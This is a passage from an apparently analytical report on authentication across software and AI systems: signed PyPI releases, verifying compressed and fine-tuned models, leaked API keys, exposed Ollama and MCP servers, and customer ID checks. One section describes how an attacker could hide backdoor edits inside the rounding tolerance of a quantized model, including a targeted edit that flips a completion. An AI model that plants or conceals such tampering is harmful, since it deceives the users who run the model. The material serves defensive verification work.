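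PyPI's second attempt began in late 2024. Many authors had already moved to "trusted publishing", in which a build service such as GitHub Actions uploads each release and the author keeps no upload password. For these projects, PyPI's standard upload tool began to produce a signed attestation automatically. The attestation ties each file to the source code and build process that produced it, and PyPI rejects any attestation that it can't verify at upload (PyPI, 2024). Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the feature, told these authors that they probably would not have to change anything (*Attestations*, 2024). Sigstore called this default an important part of the launch.

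*PyPI now supports digital attestations* reports that 20 of the 360 most popular packages had attestations at launch. In 2025, 17% of all uploads had one (PyPI, 2025). If each upload is one file, about 660,000 files had attestations that year, compared with 50,000 PGP signatures over three years.

More than 20% of files arrived through trusted publishing, so roughly four-fifths of the uploads that could have carried an attestation did. Most of the remaining gap comes from authors who have not set up trusted publishing, which they have to do themselves. The 17% counts files that users could check and does not measure how many users' programs check before installing.

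### The signature that a compressed copy loses

A model hosting site could copy PyPI's second attempt, but people rarely run a model exactly as its developer published it, which is much less of a problem with software. Some fine-tune it, training it further on their own data. Others compress it by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to around 40 gigabytes, so it fits on cheaper machines. Hugging Face (2026) says that the individuals and small groups who make these modified copies now shape a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

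Any change to a model's weights changes their hash, so the developer's signature fails on compressed copies. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new files, but that proves only who signed them. Someone who planted a backdoor during compression could also produce a valid signature. The new signature has to refer to the original model in a way that others can check.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get the same file. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, 198 were suitable for the study. The original weights and other necessary data were obtainable for up to 148 of them. None of the 198 recorded enough about the software build used for the compression to let an outsider repeat it.

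The build matters because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting, it gets 0. If it multiplies and subtracts in one operation and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001. Processors differ in which method they use, so two honest people who compress the same model can get files with different hashes.

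Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories. Using only the information on the publisher's description page, they matched one. After they added two missing details, the rounding setting and the number of bits used for each part of the model, they matched seven on ordinary PC processors and five on Arm processors like those in recent Macs. All four repositories came from one publisher, so the success rate elsewhere may be lower.

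A checker that accepts files with slight differences could miss tampering. Harmless rounding changed about 0.2% of the weights in one model, so a checker would have to tolerate such variation. The researchers estimated that an attacker could hide around two million small edits within that variation by spreading them evenly through the model. A targeted edit was even harder to spot. By changing a few weights by tiny amounts, the researchers made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

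One setting in the compression software removes most of the rounding differences and had no measurable effect on quality in their test. It was still off by default in September 2026. If the maintainers turned it on by default, anyone who compresses a model could sign a manifest listing the original's hash, the recipe and the build settings. Volunteers could repeat the compression and publish whether their files matched, so ordinary users would not have to. This would not catch an attacker who prepares an original that behaves well until somebody compresses it, because honest compression would reproduce the fault exactly.

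Fine-tuned models are harder to verify. A publisher can sign a reference to the original model, but few outsiders have the data and computing power to repeat the training and check the claim. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes a test that compares two models' weights for signs of common descent. The test gives a score rather than a yes or no, and even if it showed that a model descends from Meta's, it would not show that the later training was harmless. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the signer must measure the whole model again after even a small update. At one gigabyte a second, a 140-gigabyte model takes a little over two minutes, which is a nuisance for someone who updates a model every hour but not for someone who publishes it once.

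### The hosting site's choice

The explanation that best fits original models is that suppliers, in this case the hosting sites, leave authentication optional. A hosting site can identify the logged-in user, handles every upload and can sign on the author's behalf, as Kaggle's prototype does. Hugging Face also makes some of the most widely used programs for downloading and loading models, so it could make them check signatures. Large numbers of authors signed their packages on PyPI only when the site arranged it for them, and on Maven only when the site required it.

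Upkeep also explains a good deal, but the Python evidence can't fully separate its effect from that of defaults, because PyPI's second attempt made signing the default and removed authors' key management at the same time. Docker's experience suggests that ease alone isn't enough, since its tool also handled the technical work but reached only 1%.

The argument that nobody gains by adopting signing first is weak for original models, because one site can handle both signing and checking, but it is stronger for modified copies. If half of the publishers at each stage signed properly, a model that one person had fine-tuned and another had compressed would have an unbroken chain of signatures back to the developer only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the time. A program that accepted only models with unbroken chains would reject most of the models people use, which is the same threshold problem that arises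 with unsigned items.

Leaving signatures unchecked can also be sensible. A company that tests a model once can record the hash of the approved files and check the files against it each time the model starts. Kliukovkin calls this digest pinning, and it catches later tampering in storage without a signature from the publisher, but it can't show whether the first copy was genuine. Someone who runs a small model at home to tidy up emails has even less reason to check signatures.

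A large site could test this judgement by changing its default. If Hugging Face signed every upload automatically and many authors turned the feature off, or let their signatures break as Maven's authors did, the work of maintaining signatures would look like the main obstacle after all. If nearly every original had a valid signature and the loading programs still didn't check, the reason might be the many unsigned copies, and the first view would deserve more weight than it gets here. Interviews with companies that run downloaded models could also change this judgement, if most of them already pinned hashes and had decided that a signature would add too little.

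## Authenticating the clients of AI services

Most people never download a model. They send requests to one that runs on its developer's computers, and the developer has to check who is asking. A program usually proves this with an API key, a long random string that the provider issues to a customer and that the program includes in every request. (API stands for application programming interface, the part of a service that other programs talk to.)

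An API key is a fixed password. The provider looks up the key, finds the account it belongs to and charges that account. TLS hides the key from eavesdroppers on the network, but the provider has no other evidence of who sent the request, so it treats anyone with a copy of the key as the customer. Engineers call a credential that works this way a bearer credential.

### One stolen key

Suppose the water company uses a hosted model to summarise maintenance reports. An engineer publishes a script on GitHub with the company's API key in it. A thief copies the key and resells access to the model, running up charges of $40 an hour. Nobody notices until the monthly bill arrives for 30 × 24 × $40 = $28,800.

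With short-lived tokens, the script would log in and receive a token that works for, say, one hour. A thief who copied the token could spend at most $40. But if the script logs in with a permanent secret stored in the same file, the thief can use that secret to get new tokens, and the bill could again reach $28,800. Programs that run on a cloud company's servers can often avoid storing such a secret because the cloud platform can confirm their identity.

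A token can also be bound to a device. The company's server keeps a private key, and the provider puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. With each request, the server signs a short note that contains the address it is calling, the time and a number it uses only once. The provider refuses a token without a valid note. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an internet standard from 2023, works this way. A thief cannot use the token without the private key, but one who takes over the server can still send requests from it, and can copy the key too unless a security chip holds it.

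Checking a customer's identity does not stop a thief who uses a real key from a verified account, even if the provider has inspected the water company's registration papers and the engineer's passport. The check does make it harder for a thief to open an account under a false name.

| Scheme | What the thief needs | Cost to the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key | The key | $28,800 |
| One-hour token | The token | At most $40 |
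| Token bound to a device key | The token and control of the device's private key | Nothing, if the thief has only the token |
| Plain key on an identity-checked account | The key | $28,800 |

Identity checks can make stolen keys more valuable. If a provider reserves its best models for verified customers, a verified customer's key gives a thief access to models they could not use with their own account.

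### Keys in public code

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, searches public code on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43%, so AI secrets leaked about 27% more often per commit. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million leaked secrets of all kinds, only 34% more than in 2024, so leaks overall became slightly rarer per commit. More programmers were probably using AI services, which would raise the AI count even if nobody became more careless. No one seems to have published the number of AI keys in use, which is needed to calculate a leak rate per key.

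Owners often fail to revoke the secrets they leak. Of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022, 64% still had not been revoked in 2026, according to daily.dev's summary of the report. Tokens that last an hour would have expired on their own. Expiry is also less dangerous here than in a pumping station, because a program that calls a hosted model is already online and can renew its token automatically.

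GitHub can block a commit that contains a key it recognises. GitGuardian found that this protection was much more likely to miss keys from newer AI companies. A young company can help scanners detect its keys by giving them a distinctive pattern.

### Model servers that answer anyone

Ollama is a free program for running open models on one's own computer, and its API has no login. When installed directly, it accepts requests only from the same computer by default. The official setup for Docker, a system for packaging applications, makes it accept connections from any network the machine is on, and many tutorials tell users to configure direct installations the same way. Unless a firewall blocks the connection, a stranger can then run models at the owner's expense or delete them.

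*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily scans of the whole IPv4 internet for open Ollama servers. The scans found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but 26.4% of these appeared on only one day, and one machine can appear under several addresses, so the total is a poor guide to how many servers are open at once.

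About 10% of the addresses were open on at least 90 days, and 6,619 of those were open on at least 180. The 10% accounted for at least 2.0 million of the roughly 4.8 million daily sightings, so they made up at least two-fifths of the open servers on an average day.

Owners rarely updated their Ollama servers. Xu and colleagues found that, for each of five security flaws, at most 2.9% of the servers on an affected version had moved to a fixed one by the end of the study. Yet the share of all servers running a version older than one 2025 fix fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because new servers replaced old ones. If Ollama's developers added a login and switched it on by default, few existing servers would get it, but new ones would soon make up much of the total.

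Ollama fails at the second of the six steps because its supplier has not built in authentication. An owner who wants a login has to put another program in front of it. Hosting companies could do more than owners, since ten of them accounted for 46.7% of the sightings. They could warn customers or close Ollama's port to the internet unless a customer asked them to open it.

Other counts of open AI servers are also growing, though many use a looser definition of "open". Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 294,000 addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. Some of those tools may well require a password.

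### Tool servers for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through other software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect models to that software. An MCP server offers tools, such as searching a database or sending an email, and a client inside the agent's program calls them. If the water company put its maintenance database behind an MCP server, an assistant could look up a pump's history and close a work order. Anyone else who could reach the server could do the same, unless it checked who was calling.

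The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. The first requirement in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is "Authorization is OPTIONAL", which also appeared in the March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Authorisation means deciding what a client may do, and the server has to authenticate the client's token first. Operators who choose to use it have detailed rules to follow, based on OAuth, the system behind "log in with Google" buttons.

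1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and gives the location of its authorisation server, which issues tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, for example with a web address where a description of the client can be found.
3. The user logs in through a browser and approves what the client may do.
4. The authorisation server sends the client a one-time code. The client exchanges it for a token, after proving that it is the same program that started the process.
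5. The client sends the token with every request. The server must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server.

The last check prevents a malicious calendar service from using a token it receives to access the maintenance database. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that implementers still widely omit this check. The tokens are also bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one can use it on the server it was issued for until it expires.

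*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent survey of what operators do. The team collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. A manual check of 100 found one mistake. Of the 7,973, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The survey may undercount protected servers, because a server that rejects unauthenticated clients before replying in MCP's format might not have passed the greeting test.

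Other surveys reported worse results. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg found 1,862 servers and checked 119 by hand. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* covered 12,520 services in April 2026 and noted that its dataset had passed 21,000 by 6 May. Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested 414 servers in July for the preprint *Exposed by Design*.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
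| Goldberg | Servers that list their tools without a login | All 119 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Servers with no authentication | 40.55% of 7,973 |
| Censys | Services that listed at least one tool to its scanner | 91% of 12,520 |
| Padilla | Servers without OAuth | 91.8% of 414 |

Only the second row covers servers with no authentication. A server that lists its tools to an unauthenticated client may still require a key before running one. Padilla's figure includes servers protected by a fixed key. The comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' data is about 70%.

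Many open servers probably hold nothing worth stealing. When Zhou and colleagues inspected a random selection, most were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. Censys found about 90 services that advertise tools for running commands on the machine, with names like "run_command", though some may be decoys.

OAuth does not guarantee a sound check either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers closely and found at least one flaw in each. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws concerned dynamic client registration, a way of doing step 2 that lets a program sign itself up as a client. An attacker can register a program and lure a user into approving it. The team could test only servers open to outsiders, so it excluded 316 with strict company access controls, which may be better run. The July version of the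 protocol discourages dynamic client registration. It also now forbids clients to reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Checking the customer

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before unlocking its advanced models through the API (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some products require business records, some a personal ID and some both. The ID must be an original, physical document from a supported country, and OpenAI may also ask for a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Staff cannot override a refusal, but the customer keeps its existing access.

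Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused three Chinese AI developers of getting around this ban with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to copy Claude this way.

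| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

Anthropic says the developers bought access from resale services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. It says it identified the developers from network addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' reports of the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls that the post defends, and it did not publish the underlying data. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

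Anthropic responded with better detection and stricter checks on education, security research and startup accounts, which it said fraudsters exploited most. A rule of one account per ID would make such a campaign more expensive. If each borrowed or forged ID cost a hypothetical $15, 24,000 accounts would cost $360,000, or about two cents per exchange. A well-funded laboratory could pay that. It could also use only 1,000 accounts, but each would then have to handle about 16,500 exchanges instead of 700, which would be easier to spot. The rule would not stop a real person from passing the check and reselling access, so the provider would still have to watch for patterns in the requests.

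### Who pays for the check

Identity checks cost honest customers some privacy and sometimes their access. On OpenAI's forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)* describes a developer who completed the ID and selfie steps but was rejected, could not try again, and was left without access to GPT-5. Another user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the ID card and could not reapply. People who pass a check seldom write about it, so we can't tell from these posts how often checks fail. The burden is heaviest for people working alone, who lack the lawyers and registration papers of large companies, and for anyone whose country is not on the list of supported countries.

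A customer can replace a leaked API key in a minute but cannot change their face if a scan of it leaks. Some people, such as journalists working under a hostile government, also have good reasons not to link their questions to their passport. Some digital driving licences offer a less intrusive method. They carry the issuing authority's signature and let the holder reveal one fact, such as the country of issue, without the rest. OpenAI does not accept digital IDs, so here too a usable signature goes unchecked.

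Suppose a provider has 50,000 customers, each worth $2,000 a year, and an ID check would prevent $2 million a year in fraud and copying. If 4% of customers left for a rival with no ID check, the provider would lose $4 million, more than the check saved. If every rival required the same check and only 0.5% of customers gave up, it would lose $500,000 and gain overall. If the check also wrongly refused 1% of customers, and each lost $3,000 worth of work, those 500 customers would lose $1.5 million, which the provider's calculation leaves out. These numbers are invented and matter less than who bears each cost. The forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* shows that customers might leave, since the person who wrote it was already looking for alternatives.

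### Which explanation fits

An AI provider's customers can benefit from stronger authentication even if no other company has adopted it. The provider decides which credentials to accept, so it could refuse plain keys tomorrow on its own, and each customer who switched to bound tokens would be safer at once. Competition can still discourage providers from going first, because the first to require stronger authentication may lose business to the others. The same problem affects MCP, where an operator who requires OAuth turns away every client that doesn't support it.

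Tokens also go unused partly because they take more work than keys. A key takes a minute to paste into a script, while tokens need a login service and a program that can renew them. This is still far less work than enrolling 500 pump controllers, and providers could build most of it into the software they already supply to customers.

Suppliers' choices explain more of the missing authentication. Ollama has no login to enable, and MCP's designers left authorisation to the operator, much as ETSI did with radio authentication in TETRA. Providers also have more reason to prevent model copying than key theft, because the customer usually pays the bill for a stolen key, while the provider bears the loss when someone copies its model. Identity checks address model copying. Anderson's argument about cash machines would predict this, though providers also have legal and safety reasons for checking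 identities.

Leaving authentication off is often sensible for a server that offers public weather data or runs for an afternoon. It is much harder to defend for a customer database or a tool that runs any command it receives. The company in Zhou and colleagues' example made a mistake, since it had meant the server to be internal.

A provider can reduce the risk of losing customers by requiring verification only for products that no rival sells an equivalent of. OpenAI did roughly this when it tied verification to its advanced models. The approach works only until a rival offers a comparable model without the check, or someone publishes one that customers can run themselves.
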